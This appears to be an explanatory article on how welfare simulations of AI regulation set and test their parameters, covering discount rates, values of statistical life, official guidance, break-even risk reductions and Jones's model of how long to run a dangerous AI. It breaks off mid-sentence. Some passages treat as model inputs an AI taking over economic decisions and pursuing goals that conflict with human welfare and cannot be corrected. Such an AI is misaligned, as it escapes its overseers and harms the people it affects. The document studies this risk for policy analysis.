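# Choosing and testing welfare parameters in simulations of AI regulation

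## What a welfare simulation of AI regulation computes

A welfare simulation of AI regulation is a mathematical model that compares possible rules for artificial intelligence by their effect on human well-being. A rule might be a pause in training large systems, a tax on AI use, a system of audits, or a condition that a developer must meet before releasing an AI system. For each rule, the modeller enters its cost, the harm it might prevent, and the likelihood and timing of that harm. The simulation returns one number per rule, and the rule with the highest number ranks first.

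Much of the method comes from the economics of climate change, where people make sacrifices early for benefits that arrive late. AI regulation often involves the same trade-off. A pause gives up useful products within months, while the disaster it guards against may be years off or may never come. Economists usually justify regulation by an externality, meaning harm to people other than the decision-makers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count the public safety risks of the most capable AI systems among such externalities, and conclude that regulators have better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) includes the externality in its welfare accounts. It separates the private return on a little more AI from price adjustment, the response of incentives to risk,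 and the direct expected loss. In an unregulated competitive market, private costs and returns cancel at the margin, so the other three effects determine whether society would gain from more AI or from less.

### From consumption to a single number

A welfare function is a formula that combines a policy's benefits, harms and their timing into one number, which the modeller uses to rank policies. *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the economic and philosophical literature, sets out the standard form. For each date, the modeller converts average consumption per person into well-being (which economists call utility) and multiplies it by the number of people alive and by a weight for that date. The modeller then adds up the results over time. If the future is uncertain, each possible future counts in proportion to its probability. "Consumption" can include clean air or safety,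 provided someone can put a reasonable price on them.

The formula assumes that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. The standard version also does not account for inequality among people alive at the same time. A rule that moved income from the owners of AI companies to workers who had lost their jobs would not change average consumption, so it would not change the welfare number.

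The conversion from consumption to utility depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which is how quickly extra consumption adds less to welfare as people get richer. Most models use the formula u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ equals 1. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar adds half as much to the richer person's welfare at γ = 1 and a quarter as much at γ = 2. Another name for γ is risk aversion, because the same curve makes a certain $100 better than an even chance of $50 or $150. (Greaves writes η for this parameter, and other authors write θ.)

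To add deaths to lost consumption, a simulation must also value them in money. The value of a statistical life is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. For someone who consumes $50,000 a year, that is 200 years' consumption. These figures are illustrative; governments publish official ones.

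### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose a rule costs society benefits worth b a year for T years. In return it lowers p, the probability of a catastrophe, by Δp. The catastrophe would come t years from now and would destroy welfare worth L. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a benefit or harm counts for less the later it comes. The net value of the rule is then

Δp·L·e^(−ρt) − b(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ

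The left term is the expected loss that the rule prevents, discounted because it lies t years ahead. The right term is the sum of the yearly costs, each discounted for its own shorter delay. The rule increases welfare if the difference is positive.

A break-even value is the value of a parameter at which two policies are equally good. Here the two policies are the rule and no rule, and setting the net value to zero gives the break-even reduction in probability:

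Δp = [b(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ] ÷ L × e^(ρt)

The bracketed term divided by L is the benefit-harm ratio, which is the size of the benefits a policy gives up or gains divided by the welfare loss if the harm happens. Discounting then multiplies the threshold by e^(ρt).

Suppose a rule costs 2% of a year's consumption for two years and makes a catastrophe ten years from now, worth 100 years' consumption, less likely. At a discount rate of ρ = 2%, the rule's discounted cost is 0.0392 years' consumption and the catastrophe's is 81.9 years', so the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the catastrophe's probability by more than about 0.048 percentage points, or one chance in 2,100. At ρ = 7%, the rule's cost hardly changes but the catastrophe's falls to 49.7 years' consumption, so more than tripling the discount rate raises the threshold by only a little more than half, to about 0.075 percentage points.

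That mild effect depends on the ten-year delay. With the other inputs unchanged, later catastrophes give these thresholds:

| Years until the catastrophe | Break-even Δp at ρ = 2% | Break-even Δp at ρ = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.048% | 0.075% |
| 50 | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.29% | 41% |

So an argument about discounting that settles a question in climate policy may matter much less for an AI risk that is expected within a decade. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, L is a sum over the future years that people lose, and those years need discounting too. A constant stream of consumption that never ends is worth 1/ρ years' consumption, which is 50 years' worth at 2% and about 14 at 7%. If L takes these values instead of 100, the thresholds for a catastrophe ten years away become roughly 0.10% and 0.53%, which differ by a factor of more than five. Holding L fixed while varying ρ therefore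 understates how much the discount rate matters.

### What the discount rate contains

The discount rate on consumption has three parts:

ρ = δ + γ·g + h

The first part, δ, is pure time preference, a lower weight on well-being only because it comes later. The second, γ·g, is curvature times the growth rate of consumption per person. The third, h, is the yearly chance that the people concerned will not be there. Economists name δ + γ·g after Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 work on saving contains it. It is the return at which giving up a little consumption today for more later leaves total welfare unchanged. That return must make up for any lower weight on later well-being and for richer people gaining less from each extra unit of consumption.

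Ramsey thought δ should be zero, and many economists and philosophers have agreed. Curing a headache does the same good in any year, so the date alone gives no reason to value it less. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that this leaves out a respectable tradition, going back to David Hume, in which people may give more weight to those closer to them. Kenneth Arrow objected that, under plausible-looking assumptions, setting δ to zero would oblige people to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. But as Greaves points out, a higher γ would also reduce the required saving, so Arrow's calculation counts against a low overall discount rate but doesn't by itself show that δ is positive.

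The term γ·g is hard to set partly because γ is hard to measure. Greaves reports studies of insurance choices that put γ between 2 and 4, and studies of British taxation that imply 1.97 for 1973–74 and about 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s. The tax figures depend on the assumption that governments try to impose equal sacrifices on taxpayers. γ is also a single number that has to represent aversion to risk, to inequality between people alive today and to inequality between generations, though a person could reasonably care a great deal about one of these and little about another.

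AI makes g even harder to set, because AI policy may itself change growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume growth of 1.75% a year if AI does not take over economic decisions and between 5% and 40% if it does. At γ = 1.5, the growth part of the discount rate is about 2.6% when growth is 1.75% and 45% when growth is 30%, so no single consumption discount rate works for both. Ramsey's formula holds for small projects on a given growth path. For a policy large enough to change that path, the modeller has to compute total welfare in each future and compare the totals.

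Growiec and Prettner apply ρ to utility, after the utility function has already allowed for people getting richer, so their ρ leaves out γ·g. A ρ of 2% in a model of that type is therefore a heavier discount than 2% in the small model above, which discounts consumption directly. Anyone comparing discount rates across models of AI first has to check whether each rate applies to utility or to consumption.

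For ordinary risks, the chance of not being there is the least controversial part. Its natural measure is a hazard rate, h, which is the probability per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe within a century and an expected wait of 1,000 years. A constant hazard adds to the discount rate, but there is dispute over which hazards belong there. If the modeller includes the risk of an AI catastrophe in h and also lets the policy act on it through Δp, the model counts the same risk twice. And a hazard included in a fixed discount rate cannot fall when regulation works. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by multiplying the discount weight at each date by a separate probability that humanity has survived until then.

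The best-known dispute over these parts followed the *Stern Review*, Nicholas Stern's report on climate change for the British government. Stern set pure time preference at zero, added 0.1% a year for the chance of extinction, and took γ = 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The review called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006) replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that this conclusion depended decisively on the near-zero social discount rate and would not hold at rates consistent with the market. Greaves gives Nordhaus's rate as 5%, from δ = 1%, γ = 2 and growth of 2%. In the small model, increasing the rate from 1.4% to 5% raises the break-even Δp from 0.16% to 5.6% for a catastrophe a century away, but only from 0.045% to 0.063% for one ten years away.

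The two numbers reflected a disagreement about what a discount rate is. Nordhaus treated it as a fact observable in investment returns. Stern's defenders answered that the question is how society *ought* to weigh the future, and that market returns reflect the preferences of people now alive, in markets full of externalities. Discounting was probably not the only source of the disagreement. *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy* put both men's assumptions into one climate model and found that beliefs about growth, technical progress and the damage from warming mattered as much as beliefs about pure time preference.

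### Where the numbers come from

Calibration means setting a model's parameters by estimating them from data, borrowing official values, eliciting expert judgement or stating an illustrative assumption. These are very different kinds of support, and a table of parameters rarely shows which kind each value has.

An *estimated* value comes from data on the quantity itself. In Growiec and Prettner, the growth rate of 1.75% is approximated from historical data, and the range for γ, from 0.7 to 2, covers what they regard as the reasonable estimates in studies of actual behaviour. But those studies deal with ordinary choices about consumption and risk, while the model uses the result to calculate how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner themselves call this uncharted territory. Also, even if people behave as if γ were 2, it does not follow that a government should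 use 2.

A value is *borrowed* when a modeller or regulator takes it from someone who set it for another purpose. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation for how much benefit to society outweighs the risk of one death, because aviation had good statistics and an excellent safety record. The regulators measured the benefit by company revenue. Revenue would miss a good deal of AI's benefit, since the value of a scientific discovery may never show up in the revenue of the company whose system made it.

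An *elicited* value comes from asking people. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting. The median recommended discount rate was 2%, the mean was 2.3%, and answers ranged from 0 to 10%. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. A modeller can therefore attribute quite different values to experts from the same survey, depending on whether they use the mode, median or mean. The experts agreed more on a range, with 92% saying they would be comfortable with a discount rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. The survey asked about public projects with effects over more than a hundred years, so it offers less guidance for an AI rule whose costs and benefits all fall within ten.

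When nobody has measured a parameter, the modeller can choose an *illustrative* value to make the model run, without presenting it as a measurement. Growiec and Prettner calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from four other probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with human welfare, and that, if they do not conflict at first, it cannot correct them when they later go wrong. Setting all four to 0.5 gives about 19%. Setting them to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives about 20%. The totals are nearly equal, but in the second case the AI is certain to arrive and usually stays under human control, so growth and welfare differ. Growiec and Prettner label the four values as numerical illustrations, but a reader who sees the 20% elsewhere without that label could easily mistake it for a finding.

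A sensitivity analysis reruns a model with other parameter values to see whether its conclusion changes. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. Its main discount rate is economists' average recommendation in an expert survey, and it repeats the calculation with philosophers' average recommendation and with two rates from earlier work. This is a fair test of the discount rate, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion would survive a change in some other parameter, or in several at once.

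### Forecasts as inputs, rankings as outputs

In most of these models, the modeller assumes how dangerous AI is, so the results are not evidence of the danger. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count. Koessler and colleagues note that, with so little data from past incidents, risk estimates for advanced AI have to depend on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The judgements also vary widely. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something close to it, and these range from below 0.01% to above 95%.

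The small model also requires Δp, the amount by which a particular rule changes p. This is even harder to find than p, and a forecast of the danger does not supply it. Suppose that p is 3%, roughly the extinction risk by 2100 that users of the forecasting site Metaculus attribute to AI. To reach the break-even reduction of 0.048 percentage points, the rule must remove 1.6% of the danger. If p is 0.38%, the figure that Growiec and Prettner list for a group of "superforecasters", the rule must remove nearly 13%. (Both comparisons ignore the difference between a forecast to 2100 and a catastrophe in ten years.) An audit regime might plausibly achieve the smaller reduction, but the claim that it could achieve the larger one is much stronger and would need a separate argument.

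Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest probability of catastrophe that a planner acting for everyone would accept in exchange for faster growth, rather than predicting the probability itself. Readers can compare this break-even value with their own beliefs. The method avoids the need to forecast catastrophe, but the result still depends on γ, ρ and the growth rate, which remain unknown.

A regulator usually needs to know how the policies rank, and the ranking can be much more robust than the numbers behind it. Suppose the rule in the worked example lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Its net value is 0.043 years' consumption at a discount rate of 2% and 0.012 at 7%. The value at 7% is about 70% lower, but the rule beats doing nothing at both rates, so two people who disagree about which rate to use can both support it. If the rule lowers the probability by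 only 0.06 points, its net value is 0.010 at 2% and −0.008 at 7%, and the same two people would disagree about whether to adopt it.

The size of the number does matter when choosing an amount, such as the length of a pause or the size of a safety budget. The best amount can change whenever a parameter does, even if some action is always better than none. The zero point of the utility scale also matters when a policy changes the chance that anyone is alive, because zero is the value the model gives to being dead. If the same people exist under every policy, adding a constant to everyone's utility changes no ranking, so zero can be set wherever is convenient. Growiec and Prettner set it at a minimum level of subsistence and assume that consumption never falls below that level. Setting zero lower makes survival worth more relative to growth, which can reverse the ranking of a cautious policy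 and a fast one.

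## Values taken from government rules and other industries

A modeller who cannot measure a discount rate or a value of life can take one from government guidance. Officials have had to defend these numbers in public, and studies that use the same ones are easier to compare. But officials chose them for policies on roads, power stations and air pollution, and a new government can change them.

### Official discount rates

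Circular A-4, from the White House budget office, is the main US guide for agencies that assess the costs and benefits of regulation. Under its 2003 text, agencies do each calculation twice, at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates the after-inflation return on government bonds, which serves as a measure of how people trade spending now against spending later. The 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, which society gives up if a rule displaces investment. Agencies may add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

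A revision in November 2023 replaced the default discount rates of 3% and 7% with a rate of 2% for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, which restored the old defaults. The order concerned deregulation and contained no new evidence on how people value the future. For a $1,000 harm ten years away, the present value fell from $820 to $744 at 3% or $508 at 7%. For the same harm a century away, it fell from more than $138 (the value at a constant 2%) to $52 at 3% or about $1 at 7%.

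The British Treasury adopted a standard discount rate of 3.5% in its guide, the Green Book, in 2003, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology still applied it in its *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). The rate falls in steps for effects more than 30 years away. The Treasury built the 3.5% from the parts of the discount rate set out earlier: 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with γ = 1), and 1% for the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out a project's returns.

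The Treasury's 3.5% discount rate includes components that some models should leave out. A model that discounts utility needs only 1.5%, without the 2% for growth. A model that calculates the risk of an AI catastrophe separately should remove whatever share of the 1% allowance for catastrophe covers that risk. The 1% is large. As a constant annual hazard rate, it implies a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century, although the Treasury also meant it to cover milder upheavals.

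### Official values of life

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report three American figures for the value of a statistical life in 2021. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The central estimates were about $12.2 million at the Environmental Protection Agency and about $12.1 million at the Department of Health and Human Services. (The Department of Transportation had raised its figure to $13.7 million by 2024.) The agreement between these figures is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be, because American agencies rely mainly on one kind of evidence, the extra pay that workers get in riskier jobs. European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay for safety.

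The figure suits a rule that slightly lowers a familiar risk for many people, but it may not suit every kind of death. The Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Neither recommendation covers a disaster that kills most people at once. Modellers have to use the ordinary value for such a disaster too, as the economist Charles Jones does in his 2025 model of spending on AI safety.

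### Limits copied from other industries

A regulator may also want to know how much risk to allow. Koessler and colleagues find three main ways of deciding: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. British safety regulators took the first approach by reviewing the risks of everyday activities such as driving. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

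Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from others. Many use the same limit for the risk to one person, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, but limits for accidents that kill many people vary widely. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. An AI regulator copying a limit for accidents of this size could therefore choose between values that differ by a factor of 100,000.

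Another difficulty is that AI has no obvious counterpart to the units other industries use. American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, while nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year. Limits set per company also add up. If a regulator allowed each of ten companies a one-in-a-million risk, the public would bear about ten in a million. American space regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches, and replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

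Few regulators have weighed costs against benefits systematically. The main exception is shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit to society justifies the risk of one death. As the previous section mentioned, they took this ratio from aviation and measured the benefit by revenue. In simplified form, the calculation has two steps:

benefit required per death = aviation revenue ÷ aviation deaths

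acceptable deaths in shipping = shipping revenue ÷ benefit required per death

Suppose, for illustration, that airlines take in $2 billion in revenue for each death they cause. Under a limit based on that ratio, a ferry company with $200 million in annual revenue could cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, or an average of one per decade. The $2 billion is the airline industry's revenue per death, not a price that people put on safety, although it resembles a value of life. It also depends on the airlines' safety record, so if flying became safer, the limit for ferries would tighten even if nothing about ferries had changed.

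Applied to AI, the same illustrative ratio would let a company with $20 billion in revenue cause ten expected deaths a year. Under the ratio alone, a one-in-800-million chance each year that everyone dies would count the same as ten deaths every year. The company could also double the expected deaths whenever its revenue doubled. Koessler and colleagues conclude that there may be no industry with benefits comparable to AI's, so regulators may need to do the cost-benefit analysis themselves, even though it is difficult.

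### Weights inferred from past decisions

Modellers can also infer values from past policy. If a government gave up some economic output to save some lives, a modeller can work out what weight on lives would have made that the best choice.

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, did this for the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Their simulation belongs to a project called the AI Economist, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to increase a reward) to search for good policies. In the simulation, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. each decide how strict their restrictions are, and the federal government decides how much to pay people in subsidies. Every government has the same form of welfare function:

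F = αH + (1 − α)E

H is a health index that falls with deaths, and E is an economic index that rises with output. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the priority given to health. Trott and colleagues scale the indices so that the loosest restrictions give H = 0 and E = 1, and the strictest give H = 1 and E = 0. The economic index has a curvature of γ = 2 (they call this parameter η).

To find α, they first run the simulation with the restrictions that governments actually chose in 2020, which gives one pair of values for H and E. They assume that this pair lies on a curve of the best available trade-offs, E = (1 − H)^x, and choose x so that the curve passes through it. They then look for the α at which the actual pair gives more welfare than any other point on the curve. Setting the slope of F to zero gives

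α/(1 − α) = xE/(1 − H)

An error in the simulated economy causes an error in the inferred values. Suppose that actual policy produced H = 0.5 and E = 0.8. Then x is about 0.32 and α is about 0.34. If the simulation had put the economic cost higher, with E = 0.7, the same method would give an α of about 0.42. The governments would appear to care more about health, even though they had done nothing differently, because they would appear to have accepted a larger economic loss for it.

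Trott and colleagues do not give numerical values for the inferred weights in the paper's text. They instead report how results change when they multiply the ratio α/(1 − α). In the example above, quadrupling the ratio would raise α from 0.34 to 0.67.

At the inferred weights, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% over actual policy. Restrictions were stricter early on and loosened faster, deaths were considerably lower, and average unemployment was higher. Subsidies averaged only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion under actual policy. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the federal priority on health, average subsidies rose about 125-fold, to $4.4 trillion. In the simulation, subsidies soften the economic loss from restrictions, so a federal government that cares more about health pays the states to be stricter.

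The learned policies beat actual policy at both weights, but the size of the subsidy depends almost entirely on which weight is used. Trott and colleagues also varied how strongly unemployment and infections respond to restrictions, and the learned policies kept their advantage in most cases. That check covers factual errors in the simulation but doesn't help decide how much weight a government should put on health.

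Trott and colleagues infer α by assuming that governments chose the best available trade-off, but they then find policies that do better, which is in tension with that assumption. The simulation also uses data from the rest of 2020, which governments did not have in March. Under this method, a government that cared a great deal about lives but underestimated the virus would look as if it cared little. Trott and colleagues recommend that anyone who designs real policy this way state the priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

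### A catastrophe budget from official values

Shulman and Thornley combine an official value of life and an official discount rate to ask whether the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their baseline risks from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade is at least five ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%.

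They then propose a package of measures, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in 1,000. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
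2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half, even though Shulman and Thornley chose each official value to make the package look worse and counted only American lives. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. That part alone is worth $517 billion, so the argument does not depend on any duty to future generations. With inputs they consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a rate of 3%), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

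The choice among official values matters less than one might expect. Keeping the cost at $400 billion and the ten-year delay, the package breaks even at these reductions in risk, in percentage points:

| Discount rate | $7 million per life | $11.8 million per life | $16.5 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| 3% | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 2% | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

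The highest threshold is less than four times the lowest. The conclusion depends much more on whether the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points than on which threshold is used, and no one can determine that reduction from an official table. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If Ord's estimates are right, the package has to remove about 3% of the decade's risk to break even on the most cautious inputs. If the true risk is a tenth as large, it has to remove about a third, which is much harder to believe.

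Shulman and Thornley have better evidence for pandemics than for AI. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they project their pandemic measures would cost. They also don't have to forecast an unprecedented event, because pandemics of this size have occurred about once a century, whereas AI disasters have no such record. At most $10 billion of their package goes to AI, for work on safety and governance, so the whole package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work did nothing. The package also includes no pause or release rule, so its estimated cost leaves out the benefits of AI that a stricter policy would give up.

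Another objection is that the value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about ordinary dangers. The package would cost about $1,200 for every American, including children, and nobody has observed people paying that much for protection against a disaster they have never seen. The size of the risk reduction is a lesser problem, since 0.055 percentage points is only a few times larger than the one-in-10,000 changes that researchers often ask about. Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead. At $100,000 per year of life, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, an older threshold that American researchers still cite, the benefit is half as large and the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its measures would pass separately. They consider the $50,000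 figure outdated and without a principled basis.

A regulator who applied a risk limit from other industries would require more than one who used cost-benefit analysis. A 1% chance of death in a decade is about 0.1% a year, a thousand times the common limit of one in a million. The package would remove about a twentieth of that risk, so meeting the limit would take far more regulation. Under cost-benefit analysis, the regulator would stop adding measures when the next one cost more than it was worth.

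### Harm without a price

The British government's assessment of AI regulation had official values for most of its costs but no price for its main benefit, which was less harm from AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three options with doing nothing. The money figures are present values over ten years, in millions of pounds, at a discount rate of 3.5%:

| Option | Costs | Benefits in money | Net value | Reduction in harm |
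|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| Existing regulators must consider the principles, with central support | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| A new central regulator enforces binding rules | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

Much of the approach came from *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a government-commissioned study by Frontier Economics. The consultants estimated what firms would spend on compliance, what regulators would cost, and how much revenue the AI market would lose. The largest loss of revenue came from banning products. The consultants therefore counted a ban on a harmful product as a cost but left out the harm it prevented, which they judged impossible to quantify at the time. They warned readers not to draw conclusions from the numbers alone. They also thought they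 might have understated the costs, because they had left out effects on research and on productivity in the wider economy.

The only benefit given a monetary value was extra demand for AI from people who trusted it more. For the two options that rely on existing regulators, the department assumed that trust would rise by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It multiplied this by 40%, the share of perceived risk that regulation could affect, and by 0.12, the effect of perceived risk on the intention to buy. With AI revenues of £11.2 billion and a 10% profit margin, this gave £2.7 million of extra profit in 2023. The 0.12 came from a study of online shopping, and the department called it a weak assumption. But better evidence on trust would probably not have turned the net cost into a net benefit. Frontier Economics had estimated a rise of 0.13 points for its own version of regulation by existing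 regulators. Using that figure would increase the benefit of the middle option to about £93 million, compared with its cost of £387 million.

A different discount rate would not have turned the loss into a gain either, because costs and benefits are spread over the same decade and the middle option's yearly costs are about ten times its yearly benefits. With harm left out, every option was bound to lose money, and the option that reduced harm most lost by far the most. The department tested other assumptions, including how many firms would act and how many AI systems each firm had. These could change the size of the loss, but every test still valued harm at zero.

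The assessment gives an example of how pricing a benefit could affect its results. One study put the cost of workplace discrimination in Britain at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. The department could not say what period the study's figure covered, because the study was no longer available online. If the £100 million is a total for the decade, all three options still have a negative net value. If it is a yearly benefit, it is worth about £830 million over ten years, which gives both options that use existing regulators a positive net value but leaves the central regulator with a net loss of almost £6.7 billion.

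The department recommended the middle option despite its negative net value, after qualitatively comparing the options against the government's aims. That choice supports a rough version of the inference that Trott and colleagues made from pandemic policy. Since officials preferred the middle option to doing nothing, they must have thought its unpriced benefits exceeded its unpriced costs by at least £351 million over ten years, or about £42 million a year. Since they also preferred it to a central regulator, they must have valued the central regulator's additional unpriced benefits at less than about £7.2 billion.

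## Growth against extinction risk: Jones (2024) and Growiec and Prettner (2026)

The British assessment estimated the cost of AI rules but counted the harm they prevent as zero. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) puts a value on the worst possible harm, human extinction. He asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone much richer but might kill them all. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), contains two models, and the first is simple enough to solve by hand.

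### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose that consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and that each year of running it adds a hazard h of human extinction. (Jones writes δ for this hazard, a letter that stood for pure time preference earlier.) Society chooses only T, the number of years of use. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. With today's consumption set to 1 and the utility of being dead set to zero, expected welfare is

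W = e^(−hT) · (N/ρ) · u(e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival. N is the number of people, and dividing one year's utility by ρ gives the discounted sum of utility over all future years.

One more year of AI puts h·u(c) of utility at risk and adds g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) ÷ [c·u′(c)] = g/h

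The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar benefits them less. N and ρ cancel because they scale the loss and the gain equally.

Call today's value of a year of life v. With log utility (γ = 1), the value after T years of AI is v + gT, so the best length is

T = 1/h − v/g

Jones sets g = 10%, h = 1% and v = 6, which gives 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over those 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, compared with about 18-fold in the United States since 1870, and the chance of extinction is 33%.

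For γ above 1, utility is u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ)/(γ−1). Jones picks the constant ū separately for each γ, so that a year of life today is always worth 6 years' consumption. The best length becomes

T = ln[(g/h + 1/(γ−1)) ÷ (v + 1/(γ−1))] ÷ [(γ−1)g]

The next table changes one input at a time. Jones reports the rows for γ = 2, γ = 3 and h = 2%, and the others follow from the formulas.

| Change from the base case | Years of AI | Chance of extinction | Consumption multiplied by |
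|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 1, v = 6, h = 1%, g = 10%) | 40 | 33% | 55 |
| γ = 1.1 | 22 | 20% | 9.3 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.57 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.27 |
| v = 3 | 70 | 50% | 1,097 |
| v = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h = 2% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Near log utility, the best length of time to run the AI is most sensitive to the curvature of utility, γ. Increasing γ by a tenth cuts it from 40 years to 22, while increasing h or v by a tenth cuts it to 31 or 34 years, respectively. But γ doesn't affect whether society should turn the AI on at all, which depends only on whether v is below g/h. At v = 6 and 10% growth, the break-even hazard is 1.7% a year for every γ.

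### Where the inputs come from

Jones's hazard rates and growth rate are illustrative. He calls the two hazard rates "completely made up", and he chose 10% growth, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

The choice of v = 6 is better supported. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. The Department of Transportation's range for 2021, from $7 million to $16.5 million, would put v between 4.4 and 10.3. Across that range, the best length of time to run the AI under log utility falls from 56 years, with a 43% chance of extinction, to zero. At γ = 2, it falls only from about seven years to zero.

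Dividing by 40 also treats a year of life at 79 as worth as much today as the coming year. If people discount their own later years at 3%, the same official figure of $10 million works out at $429,000 a year and v is 10.7. This routine choice would change the base-case result from running the AI for 40 years to never running it.

The value of a year of life also differs between people. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would want the AI to run for 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would not want it to run at all.

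### Why bounded utility caps the benefit

At γ = 2, with v = 6, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it never reaches 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore improve life by only a sixth. A planner who could have it immediately, and who expected no growth otherwise, would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because six sevenths of 7 is 6. In general the highest acceptable risk is

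1 ÷ [1 + (γ−1)v]

This gives 25% at γ = 1.5, 14% at γ = 2 and 8% at γ = 3. Log utility is unbounded, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1.

The ceiling comes from the formula, though, and nobody has measured it. Estimates of γ are based on ordinary choices, which provide very little evidence about how much better life could be at 55 times today's consumption. Two curves that fit today's data equally well can differ completely at that level.

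### Economic growth without AI, and longer lives

Jones's second model is more realistic in two ways. Consumption grows at 2% a year even without AI, and both growth and deaths unfold over time. Society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and extinction either happens immediately, with probability p, or never happens. The break-even probability is

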